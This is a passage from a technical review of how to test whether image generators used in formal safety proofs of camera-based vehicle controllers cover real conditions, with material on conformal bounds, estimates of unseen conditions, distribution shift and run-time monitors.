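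Bau and colleagues also reduced the comparison to a single number by applying the Fréchet formula to the object areas. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an older design, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of the training photographs were 5.57 apart, so sampling error accounts for only part of even the lowest distance. The separate class averages are more useful to an engineer, though, because they show which object classes to check.

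These averages describe what the generator usually produces, which may be narrower than its full range. Bau and colleagues therefore took photographs containing the neglected objects and searched for the closest image the generator could produce. Gradient descent on the latent vector failed for the 15-layer Progressive GAN, even when the target was a generated image.

Instead, they split the generator into G(z) = F(E(z)), where E is several early layers and F is the rest. They then solved the easier problem of finding the best input r to F, without requiring that any latent vector z produce r. F can produce every image that G can, so an image outside F's range is also outside G's.

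A close match in this enlarged set is no evidence of coverage, but a clear mismatch is stronger evidence of an omission than it would be in the original latent space. On generated images, the method was more than 99% accurate. On photographs, it reproduced much of the scene but left out large human figures and the parallel lines of fences entirely, rather than drawing them badly.

This falls just short of proving that F cannot produce a person, because the search starts from an encoder's guess and penalizes large departures from what the early layers would compute, so it doesn't explore the whole range of F. The search could also get stuck on a photograph even though it works on generated images. A proof would require a certified lower bound on the distance.

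The same comparison would work for a road camera if a segmentation network could label lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians, and if engineers made the comparison separately for each group of similar states. It would be less useful for a wet surface or a low sun, which change how objects look without adding new ones. Engineers would need a network that labels weather and lighting for those conditions. The 8-by-16 images in the taxi study are probably too small to segment.

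### Rare cases in diffusion models

Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. They learn by removing noise from training images, without a discriminator, so the argument about small discriminators doesn't apply to them, but they still have trouble with rare cases.

In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models trained on datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones generated less varied, lower-quality images of the rare classes. They attribute this to overlap between rare and common classes in the network's internal representations, which causes the model to mix features of common classes into images of rare ones. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports a different symptom in a standard diffusion model, whose images of rare classes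 mostly clustered around the few training images.

The image generator Stable Diffusion shows a similar weakness. In *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025), its images of rare classes from the iNaturalist dataset had a precision of 0.70 but a recall of only 0.15. A new sampling method raised recall to 0.19 at most. A model with such scores can generate convincing images of a rare class and still miss most of its variety. The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms, but the gap between precision and recall fits the other findings.

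When random samples have low recall, the missing images may still lie within the model's range. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, investigated this possibility for video world models, which predict future camera images from past images and a planned action. In their setting, the initial noise fully determines the video, so it acts as a latent vector. In the driving model, this vector has about a million numbers. They used gradient steps to change the noise until a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images or video) was more likely to confirm an event such as a collision. A second term in the objective kept the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise can produce implausible videos.

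Seo and colleagues detected 94% of serious outcomes, such as task failures, with this search and 54% without it. The models could therefore generate many of these events, but too rarely for them to appear in a few samples. Engineers have to search for a condition before they can establish that it is missing from a model's output range.

### Should the generator have latent variables?

A generator can also fail to produce a condition because its inputs cannot represent it. Two groups that verify vision-based controllers disagree mainly about this issue. Geng and colleagues removed the latent vector because its limits have no physical meaning and loosen the verifier's bounds, so their generator produces one image for each state.

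Akinwande and colleagues object that one image per state omits the environmental variation that makes vision-based control hard to verify. They keep latent variables but give each a physical meaning.

The case for a latent variable is stronger for outdoor cameras. Suppose that for a given state, a pixel has brightness 0.8 in half of the frames and 0.2 in the other half, depending on the sun. A generator without a latent variable can output only one value for that state. If it minimises the squared error, it outputs 0.5, which is 0.3 away from the brightness in every frame. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the state doesn't determine the brightness.

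Geng and colleagues chose tasks that largely avoid this problem. They define the camera as a function that returns one image for each state, and three of their four tasks are simple games. If the state determines the image, a latent variable only adds extra images, so it makes sense to remove it. They acknowledge that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting.

In the generator of Akinwande and colleagues, the first layer receives only the state and lays out the scene, which later layers enlarge into an image. The latent variables act near the end, where they rescale and shift whole channels of the image. A channel h becomes (1 + a(z))h + b(z), where z is the latent vector and a and b are each a linear function plus a constant. This design encourages the network to use the state for shapes and the latent variables for lighting.

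The model learns to reproduce each simulated frame from its recorded state and, where available, its recorded physical condition, without training against a discriminator. Omitting a condition therefore increases the error on every frame that shows it, which makes mode collapse less likely. Mode collapse is still possible because a rare condition contributes little to the total error.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their models and the GANs from the taxi and braking studies on simulated frames that their own models had not been trained on. The table gives the root mean square error per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For the taxi task, it includes only the largest of their three models.

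| Task | Generator | Parameters | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small GAN used in the proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
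| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models did better in every case, and the small taxi GAN did worse even though it had been trained on the test frames. According to the appendix on the evaluation, each generator produced one image per frame, and the latent numbers were fixed at the centre of their range for the GANs and for the world models without a physical latent variable. The errors therefore measure typical fidelity rather than coverage. The colour world model received the actual height of the sun for each frame, so it was the only model in the colour task with information about the lighting.

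Scoring at one latent setting can rank two generators in the wrong order. Suppose that at some state, a pixel is white in half of the frames, where a dash is visible, and black in the rest. A generator without a latent variable makes the pixel grey, with an error of 0.5 on every frame. A GAN whose latent variable switches the dash on and off can match every frame exactly. But if the GAN is scored only at its central latent value, and that value shows the dash, its error is 0 on half of the frames and 1 on the other half, which gives a root mean square error of 0.71. The GAN then scores worse than the first generator, which matches none of the frames.

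Geng and colleagues averaged the GAN's error over eight random latent draws, which has a similar effect. Even a GAN that matched the camera's distribution perfectly would have twice the mean squared error of a generator that always returned the average image. Their GANs had 3.2 to 16.6 times the error of the model without a latent vector, so this effect cannot explain the whole difference.

A fair test of coverage would search the latent box separately for each frame and compare the smallest errors. This might change little for the grey braking GAN, because its latent box is so small that its error of 0.1862 may already be close to the lowest possible within the verified box. However, the GAN's training frames have not been published. If they came from a different simulator setup, part of the error would reflect that difference.

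Even the better generator is far from an exact match. In a colour frame of 32 by 32 pixels, an error of 0.1181 gives the same average squared distance as changing about 14 pixels from black to white, so a tolerance of that size could hide a distant car.

Only the colour result is evidence for physical latent variables, and that model has one, the sun's altitude between 0° and 90°. Akinwande and colleagues define the braking environment as covering both lighting and weather, but their generator has no input for rain or fog and never places the sun below the horizon. The design excludes these conditions, though naming the latent variable makes the omission easy to see. An advantage of unnamed latent variables is that they may capture variation nobody thought to list or measure.

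### Conditions that the camera never recorded

If a condition is absent from all recordings, no test on those recordings can reveal it. Suppose two runways are identical except that snow never lies on runway A, while one frame in 1,000 from runway B shows snow. A set of 1,000 independent frames from B has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no snow. Such a set could just as well have come from A, so any score computed from it would be the same for either runway. Keeping some of the frames for testing doesn't help, because they contain no snow either.

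More independent frames reduce the risk. With 2,995 frames, the probability of missing the snow falls below 5%. About 7,600 frames give a 95% chance of recording all of 100 conditions that each appear in one frame in 1,000. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a similar calculation to find how many recorded traffic scenarios are needed to include, with a stated confidence, every category above a chosen frequency.

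However, consecutive video frames are far from independent. A camera that records 20 frames per second collects 7,600 frames in just over six minutes, during which the weather hardly changes. The colour braking dataset has 13,056 frames, but they come from 240 simulated runs, each with a single sun altitude, and only 150 were used for training. A condition that affects one run in 100 has a 22% chance of being absent from 150 independent runs.

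The recordings can still give a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which came out of codebreaking in the Second World War, gives the total probability of all conditions not yet seen:

estimated unseen probability = number of conditions seen exactly once / number of observations.

If engineers label 1,000 independent frames and find 12 conditions that appear only once, they should expect about 1.2% of new frames to show a condition that is not in the recordings. This estimate comes from treating each frame in turn as a new observation and finding the share whose condition appears in no other frame, which here is 12 of the 1,000.

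The estimate is too imprecise for very rare conditions. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n observations. With 1,000 frames, the typical error can be as large as 2.5 percentage points, 25 times the frequency of snow on runway B. Reducing it to 0.1 points in the worst case would take about 610,000 independent frames. If snow is the only rare condition and everything else appears many times, the estimate is exactly zero. A different formula would not solve this in general. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the frequencies, no estimator of the unseen probability is accurate in relative terms.

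The estimate is less accurate for video, where successive observations tend to repeat. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that it can fail completely on such data. Suppose a car makes ten long drives, each in a different kind of weather. Every kind appears in thousands of frames, so none appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, even though each drive had weather that the other nine did not. Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate by ignoring a window of neighbouring observations when checking whether a condition appears elsewhere. The window has to be longer than conditions usually last, which for weather may mean hours.

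One example of a condition may also not be enough to train a generator. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to the total probability of conditions with fewer than a required number of examples.

All of these estimates require someone to sort the frames into conditions. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, uses distances between observations instead, and estimates the probability that a new observation lies more than a distance r from every recorded one. The estimate is the share of recorded observations that have no other recorded observation within r. For n independent observations, its root mean square error is at most √(7/n), which is 2.6 percentage points for 10,000 frames.

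This version gives a bound on coverage. If every recorded frame lies within ε of the generator's range, and a new frame lies within r of a recorded one from the same state, the new frame is within ε + r of the range. The unseen probability then limits how often a new frame can lie farther away. In practice, r must be large enough to allow for sensor noise. With 128 pixels and a noise level of 0.02, two frames of the same motionless scene are about 0.32 apart from noise alone. The two frames' states will also differ slightly, so the bound must allow for how much the generated image changes between them.

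### Testing one condition at a time

Every estimate of unseen conditions assumes that new frames come from the same source as the recordings. Test drives can violate this assumption systematically. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the usual driving datasets contain almost no collisions, partly because drivers brake or swerve in time. Dangerous situations in the recordings therefore nearly always end well, and more recordings of the same kind would repeat this pattern.

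The study tested driving models on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision. Each model received the image from half a second before the impact and the car's recorded path, and had to generate what came next. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. In the remaining scenes, the car often left its given path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A new model whose training included 6,194 crash clips produced a collision in 86% of the scenes. On 50 dashcam clips without a collision, it wrongly produced one in 8%, compared with 2% for the other two.

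The crash clips may not account for the whole improvement, because the new model also used a training loss that emphasised other road users and was trained on dashcam footage of the same kind as the test scenes. The test also measures what the models typically generate, so Vista might produce more collisions if someone searched for them. Even so, the usual quality scores did not show such a large difference. On routine driving, the new model's scores were similar to or better than those of the other two.

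Testing each condition separately prevents common cases from hiding rare ones. To test for snow, engineers need new frames from a snowy runway, recorded in many states and kept out of training. They can then search the latent box for the closest match to each frame and report the largest projection distance for snow separately.

Deliberate recording also takes far fewer frames. Waiting for 50 independent frames of a condition that appears once in 1,000 would take 50,000 frames on average, while recording 50 frames for each of 60 planned combinations of weather, light and road surface takes 3,000. Some conditions have to be staged. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested its model on pedestrians by pulling a dummy across the path of a research van, in dry and snowy conditions, and using the predicted videos to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started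 to cross, the new model's predictions led to braking at every decision, and Vista's led to braking at 30% of them.

The weak point of this approach is its list of conditions, which includes only those someone thought of. Accident reports and footage from other vehicles can add to the list. The Good–Turing estimate roughly indicates how much is still missing, but only for conditions that the recording vehicles could have encountered.

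## Statistical bounds on projection distance

Recorded frames give an upper bound on how often future frames from the same source will lie farther than ε from the generator's range. The bound requires no knowledge of how the distances are distributed, but it does not guarantee that every future frame will lie within ε. A proof that uses this bound in place of the coverage premise therefore establishes safety with some probability rather than with certainty.

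### Computing the radius

The standard method is conformal prediction, which takes a bound from the sorted errors of a calibration set. Here the calibration set consists of n real frames with known states. None of these frames were used to train the generator or choose the latent box.

1. Search the latent box for the generated image closest to each frame, with the state fixed, and record the distance.
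2. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and take the distance of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This distance is ε.
4. Verify the controller on every image within ε of a generated image, instead of on the generated images alone.

With 999 frames and a miss rate of 1%, k is 990, so nine calibration frames lie beyond ε. If a new frame comes from the same source and no two distances are equal, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined set. It exceeds ε only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 1%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the general result almost obvious. The result requires only that the frames be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration and new frames is equally probable. Independent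 frames from one source meet this condition.

The rank k cannot exceed n, so a small miss rate requires a large calibration set. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 frames, and one in a million requires at least 999,999.

An inexact search for the closest image can only overstate the distances, so the recorded distance of rank k is at least the true distance of rank k. The bound stays valid, but ε is larger than necessary, which makes the controller harder to verify.

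The bound holds even when searches are inexact, so engineers can save computation by using an encoder to get a quick first result for every frame, then running a long gradient search only on the frames with the largest distances. Better results for the other frames wouldn't change ε.

### What one calibration set guarantees

The 1% in this example is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. The radius from the one set they have may cover more or less than 99% of new frames. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this share follows a Beta distribution if there are no ties. Hulsman (2022) proves in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that ties can only increase it.

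With 99 calibration frames and a target miss rate of 1%, ε is the largest of the 99 distances. In 37% of calibration sets (0.99⁹⁹), this ε covers less than 99% of new frames. With 999 frames, that share rises to about 46%, but the shortfalls are smaller. One set in 20 covers less than 97.0% of new frames with 99 calibration frames, and less than 98.4% with 999.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) used conformal prediction in an experiment to set rules for predicting robot failures. The average error rate met the guarantee, but many individual rules did not.

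A tolerance bound is a guarantee for the particular calibration set that engineers have: with confidence 1 − δ, the radius covers at least a share 1 − α of new frames. Suppose engineers fix a radius in advance and test it on n independent frames, all of which lie within it. If the true miss rate were α or more, the probability of this result would be at most (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1% and n = 299, that is 4.95%, so 299 frames without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the radius covers at least 99% of frames.

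Engineers can fix the radius ε in advance or set it to the largest of 299 calibration distances, and the calculation and guarantee are the same either way. Fixing ε first is useful when the verifier can only handle a limited radius, because engineers can find the largest ε for which the proof succeeds and then test that value. Allowing one miss raises the required number of frames from 299 to 473. If 12 of 1,000 frames are misses, the miss rate is at most about 1.9% with 95% confidence.

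These figures use the exact binomial distribution. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give a simpler method, which reduces α by √(ln(1/δ)/2n) before computing the rank. For a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence, the reduced α is positive only with about 15,000 frames or more, so the exact version is better for rare misses. Vovk derives the same correction and calls it somewhat crude.

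Even the exact version of the bound requires about 3/α independent frames without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most α. For a miss rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million frames. A camera that records 20 frames per second collects that many in 42 hours, but they are not independent. If frames had to be ten minutes apart to count as independent, recording them would take 57 years.

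### From frames to runs

The safety proof applies to a run only if every frame lies within ε of the model's output range, so covering 99% of frames is a weak guarantee. At the braking study's 20 control steps per second, a 16-second run has 320 frames. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of falling outside that distance, the probability that all 320 are covered is 0.99³²⁰, or about 4%.

One remedy is to require a lower miss rate for each frame. The probability of at least one miss in a run is at most the sum of the frames' miss probabilities, whether or not the frames are independent. An average miss rate per frame of 1% divided by 320, or one in 32,000, is therefore enough for 99% of runs to have no miss. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) adds up failure probabilities in this way to bound the errors of a learned model of a system's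 motion. Bounding each time step separately, as that paper does, would allow a smaller radius where the generator is accurate, but each step would need its own calibration data.

Engineers can instead score each run by its largest per-frame projection distance, treat each score as a single observation, and rank the runs in the same way. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) does this with a different quantity, the largest difference between two systems' actions over a run.

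The table gives the least data that each method needs to cover every frame in 99% of 320-frame runs.

| Method | Averaged over calibration sets | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One radius, calibrated on single frames | 31,999 independent frames | about 95,900 independent frames |
| A separate radius for each time step | 31,999 independent runs | about 280,000 independent runs |
| Largest distance in each run | 99 independent runs | 299 independent runs |

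Scoring whole runs allows the frames within a run to depend on each other in any way, but it doesn't reduce the number of searches, since 299 runs contain 95,680 frames. Recording 299 runs of 16 seconds takes about 80 minutes of driving, plus the time needed between runs to make them independent.

If the safety and dynamics premises also hold, every covered run is safe. The 299 runs then show, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle is safe in at least 99% of runs from the same source.

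However, the same runs could support this claim without a generator or a proof. If the controller under test drove all 299 runs and none ended in a failure, its failure rate is below 1% with the same 95% confidence. This test is also easier to pass, because a run can be safe even if some of its frames lie outside the tolerance. The projection bound is worth the extra work only if it applies to runs that the controller hasn't driven, for example if engineers can reuse one set of recordings for many controllers.

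### Theorem 4.2 and its 2,000 starting states

Ma and colleagues also combine a proof with a statistical bound, but they sample starting states instead of frames. They draw N independent starting states from the distribution in which the vehicle will begin its runs. For each one, the verifier tries to prove that the vehicle stays safe for K steps under every latent vector. If it succeeds for V of them, Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

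Pr(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the share in a sample of size N differs from the true share by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the theorem. Theorem 4.1 extends the result from generated images to camera frames, assuming that every frame lies within ε of the generator's range.

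Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence the margin is √(ln 40/4000), or 0.030, so even if the verifier succeeds for all 2,000, the theorem guarantees safety for only 97.0% of starting states. The exact binomial calculation would give 99.85% in that case.

Neither figure includes uncertainty about the camera. Sampling more than the 2,000 states would shrink the margin but would not test any real frames. The image tolerance remains an assumption about all states and environments.

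A run-level bound on projection distance could replace that assumption. Suppose the verifier succeeds for all 2,000 starting states with the tolerance included, and 368 independent runs with starts from the same distribution all stay within ε. Requiring 97.5% confidence for each part gives 95% confidence overall. The margin for the starting states is then 0.033 and the bound on the fraction of uncovered runs is 0.010, so at least 95.7% of runs are safe, provided the dynamics premise holds. Ma and colleagues did not do this calculation. For the 2025 version's model car, they annotated 400 camera images by hand and fine-tuned the generator on them, so those images can't be used for calibration.

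### Conditions hidden in the permitted misses

A bound on 99% of runs doesn't limit how the remaining 1% can fail. If 1% of runs take place in fog and the generator can't match any foggy frame, the bound is still correct, although no foggy run is covered. A fleet making 1,000 runs a day would average about ten uncovered runs a day, and on a foggy day all of its runs might be uncovered.

A statistical bound on projection distance cannot provide the worst-case guarantee that Theorem 4.1 requires, however much data is used. More data can only reduce the share of images that may exceed the bound. For some purposes a small enough share would be acceptable, since physical components also fail occasionally, but the result should then be reported as a failure rate, not as a proof of safety.

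Engineers can at least prevent common conditions from hiding rare ones by calibrating each condition separately. Vovk describes a version of conformal prediction that ranks each new observation only against calibration data from its own category. A separate tolerance bound for each of 60 combinations of weather, light and road surface requires 299 runs per combination, or 17,940 in total. For all 60 bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, engineers need 706 runs per combination, or 42,360 in total.

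The categories can't become arbitrarily fine. Vovk proves that a method which makes no assumptions about the distribution cannot give useful guarantees for every exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a vehicle's position. At high confidence levels, its bounds would nearly always be infinite. A guarantee for each state therefore needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the projection distance changes from one state to the next.

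Independence can also fail between runs. If engineers record 299 runs on ten days and the weather hardly changes within a day, they have only ten independent samples of weather. If they score each day by its largest distance and set the radius to the highest score, a new day's score will exceed that radius with a probability of at most 1 in 11. With 95% confidence, the radius covers at least 74% of days.

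### Changes in the weather

The bounds assume that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. This assumption fails if a vehicle calibrated in summer drives in autumn. If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can reweight the calibration runs, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proposes. Each run's weight is the likelihood ratio, the probability of its conditions in the new setting divided by their probability during calibration.

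Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calibration runs took place in rain, but 30% of future runs will. Each rainy run gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each dry run a weight of 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. Suppose also that every rainy run has a larger distance than any dry run, and that a 10% miss rate is acceptable. Without weights, 99 calibration runs lie beyond the radius, including all 50 rainy ones. With weights, only 15 do, all of them rainy. The weighted radius depends slightly on whether the new run is rainy, but a verifier needs one value for all runs, so this example uses the larger of the two. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the radius grows whenever difficult inputs are more common in the new setting.

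Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted runs determine the result. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of runs is n divided by the average squared weight. In the example this average is 2.3, so the 1,000 runs count as about 430. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives tolerance-type guarantees for weighted bounds. It finds that the loss from reweighting depends on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus one, and on the average weight in the part of the new population where the weights are largest, rather than on the largest weight alone. The bound can therefore still be useful when a few runs have very large weights.

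Reweighting requires that the likelihood ratio is known and that the distances within each condition keep the same distribution. Both requirements are difficult to meet on the road. For example, rain at night on a worn road may produce larger distances than the rain in the recordings. If no calibration run took place in snow, no weight can make up for the missing data.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) addresses unknown changes. Its method reweights for the known part of a shift, then takes a higher quantile, chosen so that the bound holds for every distribution within a stated divergence of the calibration data. Total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, gives a simple example. If this change is at most 0.5 percentage points, a radius that covers 99.5% of the old runs covers at least 99% of the new ones. If it may exceed 1 percentage point, even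 a radius that covers every old run can't guarantee 99% coverage of the new ones. When misses have to be rare, robust bounds are therefore useful for small changes but not for large ones, such as the arrival of winter. Users also have to choose the size of the permitted shift, and they can't confirm that choice from the calibration data.

### Changes caused by the controller

The controller also influences which images the camera records. If a careful human driver recorded the calibration runs, nearly all the frames show the road from close to the centre line. A new controller may drift two metres to the side, where the generator might be much worse. Its runs then have a different distribution from the calibration runs, even if the weather is identical. Reweighting helps little, because the human driver may never have visited those states.

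Engineers can make the bound depend less on the controller by scoring recording sessions instead of runs. In each session, they would record frames from a dense grid of states under one set of conditions and score the session by its largest projection distance. If conditions stay the same during a run, a session with a score within ε covers that run, whichever of the grid states the controller visits. The radius needs an allowance for states between the grid points and for fresh sensor noise. With 299 independent sessions, the bound would then apply even to controllers not yet built, whereas a bound based on counting failures would not.

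Such sessions are feasible for an aircraft on a runway because a tow vehicle can place the camera at chosen offsets and angles. They would be much harder for a car in traffic, where the scene depends on other road users who react to the car.

### Radii that are too large to verify

A statistically valid radius may still be useless if no controller is safe on every image within it. In the earlier example of sensor noise in million-pixel frames, calibration would correctly return a radius of about 20, which is large enough to include images with a car erased. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* criticises pixel-distance limits in general because many real effects change an image in only a few ways, while a ball in pixel space permits changes in every direction.

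The extra images also make the computation harder. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues left combining generated images with pixel noise to future work. Geng and colleagues point out that the verifier's error enters through the image at every step, so the effect of any added tolerance would build up over a run. Akinwande and colleagues resolved just over 80% of the state space in the colour version of the braking task without any image tolerance. Adding a tolerance would give the verifier another 3,072 free inputs, one for each colour value of a 32 by 32 image.

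The conformal argument works for any error measure chosen before calibration, so engineers can choose one that makes the radius more useful. For a verifier that works with intervals, they can divide each pixel's difference by a typical error for that pixel, estimated from separate frames, and take the largest result. Suppose the typical error is 0.01 in the sky and 0.1 along the edge of the runway. If the calibrated radius is 2, sky pixels may change by up to 0.02 and edge pixels by up to 0.2. A single limit for all pixels would probably have to be about 0.2. The search for the closest image must then minimise this largest scaled difference.

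Scaling doesn't fix an inaccurate generator. If the generator often puts the edge of the runway in the wrong place, the pixels around that edge need wide limits, and those are the pixels the controller uses to steer.

### Measuring the distance during operation

A vehicle could also measure the projection distance while it drives. A run-time monitor would search for a generated image within ε of each new frame, and hand control to a fallback, such as emergency braking, if it found none. The proof would then apply to every frame that the monitor accepts, even in weather missing from the recorded data. Calibration would still predict how often the monitor triggers the fallback, but the safety claim would no longer depend on it.

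The search can be approximate. An encoder can propose a latent vector, and one pass through the generator is enough to check whether the resulting image is within ε of the camera frame. If the encoder makes a mistake, the monitor raises a false alarm, but it never accepts a frame outside the tolerance. At 20 frames per second, the monitor has only 50 milliseconds per frame, while a gradient search can take minutes.

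A more serious difficulty is that the vehicle's state is recorded during calibration but unknown on the road, where the camera may be the main source of information about it. If the monitor searches over all states, it may accept a frame that matches an image for the wrong state, as in the earlier glare example. The monitor therefore needs a second sensor, such as satellite positioning. If that sensor is accurate to within half a metre, the monitor can search only the states within half a metre of the reading, and the verifier has to allow for the same uncertainty.

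Existing monitors compare images with a learned model but don't check whether the images belong to a verified set. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys methods that pass each frame through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and compare the reconstruction error with a fixed threshold. In simulation, such methods have detected unexpected weather before a vehicle misbehaved. But the autoencoder is a different network from the generator in a safety proof, so a small reconstruction error doesn't show that the frame is within ε of the verified images.

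Conformal methods can set the alarm threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos did this in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, where they tested monitors on simulated braking with varying rain. The calibration controls the rate of alarms on familiar images but doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects unfamiliar ones.

Thresholds are hard to choose in practice. *MarMot* (2023) compared monitors for a lane-keeping network on images from a small physical rover and from simulation. Its method for setting thresholds caused false alarms in many cases. One type of autoencoder was more sensitive than the others to anomalies in the physical camera's images, but less sensitive in simulation. A threshold or monitor that works in a simulator may therefore need to change for a real camera.

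A radius calibrated on single frames would cause frequent false alarms. At a 1% miss rate, a 320-frame run would average 3.2 false alarms. A radius calibrated on whole runs would limit false alarms to about 1% of runs, but the verifier would have to accept a larger radius.

The fallback also has to be safe. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) combined a detector with a fallback controller for a taxiing aircraft. The detector is a classifier trained to recognise images that lead to failures of the whole system. This fits the purpose of a monitor better than image similarity does, but it gives no guarantee for new kinds of image. Stopping is a reasonable response for an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, but a car may get the alarm when it is already too close to an obstacle to stop. A complete proof would therefore have to show that the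 fallback is safe from every state in which an alarm can occur.

### PAC-Bayes bounds on reconstruction error

Another family of bounds, called PAC-Bayes, limits a network's average error on new data using its error on training data. The method treats the trained network as a probability distribution over weights, and compares it with a prior distribution chosen without those data. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

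average new loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained distribution from the prior. With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.009 if KL is zero and 0.71 if KL is 60,000. The bound is therefore useful only if training moves the weights a limited distance from the prior.

*On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs* (Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applied PAC-Bayesian bounds on reconstruction loss to variational autoencoders for handwritten digits and characters. For autoencoders trained with the usual objective, the bounds were vacuous, meaning no lower than the largest possible loss. Training the networks to minimise the bound itself gave reasonably tight guarantees, with test errors similar to those of the best ordinary autoencoder. Reducing the weight of the KL term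 during training improved the reconstructions but made the guarantees vacuous again.

*Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) bounds the average Euclidean distance between an image and its reconstruction, which is closer to the quantity in the coverage premise. If the decoder serves as the generator and the latent vectors stay in the box, each image's distance to its reconstruction is an upper bound on its projection distance. But the paper's bound includes the term K₁K₂Δ, where K₁ and K₂ limit how strongly the encoder and decoder can magnify differences, and Δ is the largest distance between two possible images. An autoencoder that accurately reproduces the most distant images has to keep them far apart, so K₁K₂ can't be much below 1, and the term alone is nearly as large as the greatest possible error. A more general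 version replaces Δ with the average distance between images, but that is roughly the error from using a random training image as the reconstruction.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) also concerns an average, the expected squared error of linear models. An average only weakly limits how often large errors occur. If the average distance is 0.2, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most 10% of frames have a distance above 2. It guarantees at most 1% only above a distance of 20, which is more than the largest possible distance between two images of 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1, about 11.3.

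PAC-Bayes may help train generators that reconstruct new images as well as they reconstruct training images. Some versions also let engineers train on all their data, which matters when frames are scarce, but the bound by Mbacke and colleagues requires separate samples. A calibration set of 299 runs is a simpler way to choose a tolerance, and it limits the rare large distances directly. Vovk remarks that estimates from held-out data have proved surprisingly hard to beat.

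## Comparing the controller's behaviour on real and generated images

A tolerance measured in pixels must cover every difference between a real frame and the generator's range, including differences that do not affect the controller. This is one reason calibrated radii can be too large to verify. The camera influences the vehicle only through the controller's actions, so a generator is good enough for a safety proof if the controller acts on its images as it would on real frames, even if the images look wrong.

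### Action error

For a real frame x recorded in state s, the action error is the difference between the controller's action on the frame and its action on the generated image:

|C(x) − C(G(s))|.

Geng and colleagues make a small average action error the formal goal of their training. Their generator has no latent vector, so there is one generated image per state. With a latent vector, the relevant quantity is the smallest difference over the latent box,

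min over z in Z of |C(x) − C(G(s, z))|,

because the verifier checks the actions for all of these images.

Action error can replace projection distance in the argument that transfers a proof to the physical vehicle. The coverage premise then requires an action error of at most γ for every real frame. The safety premise requires that the vehicle avoid failure whenever each action is within γ of one the controller takes on some generated image for the current state. This makes verification much easier, because the verifier only has to widen its bounds on the action by γ at each end and no longer needs a free input for every pixel. In the taxi study, a γ of 0.37 degrees of steering would allow for a half-metre error in the position estimate.

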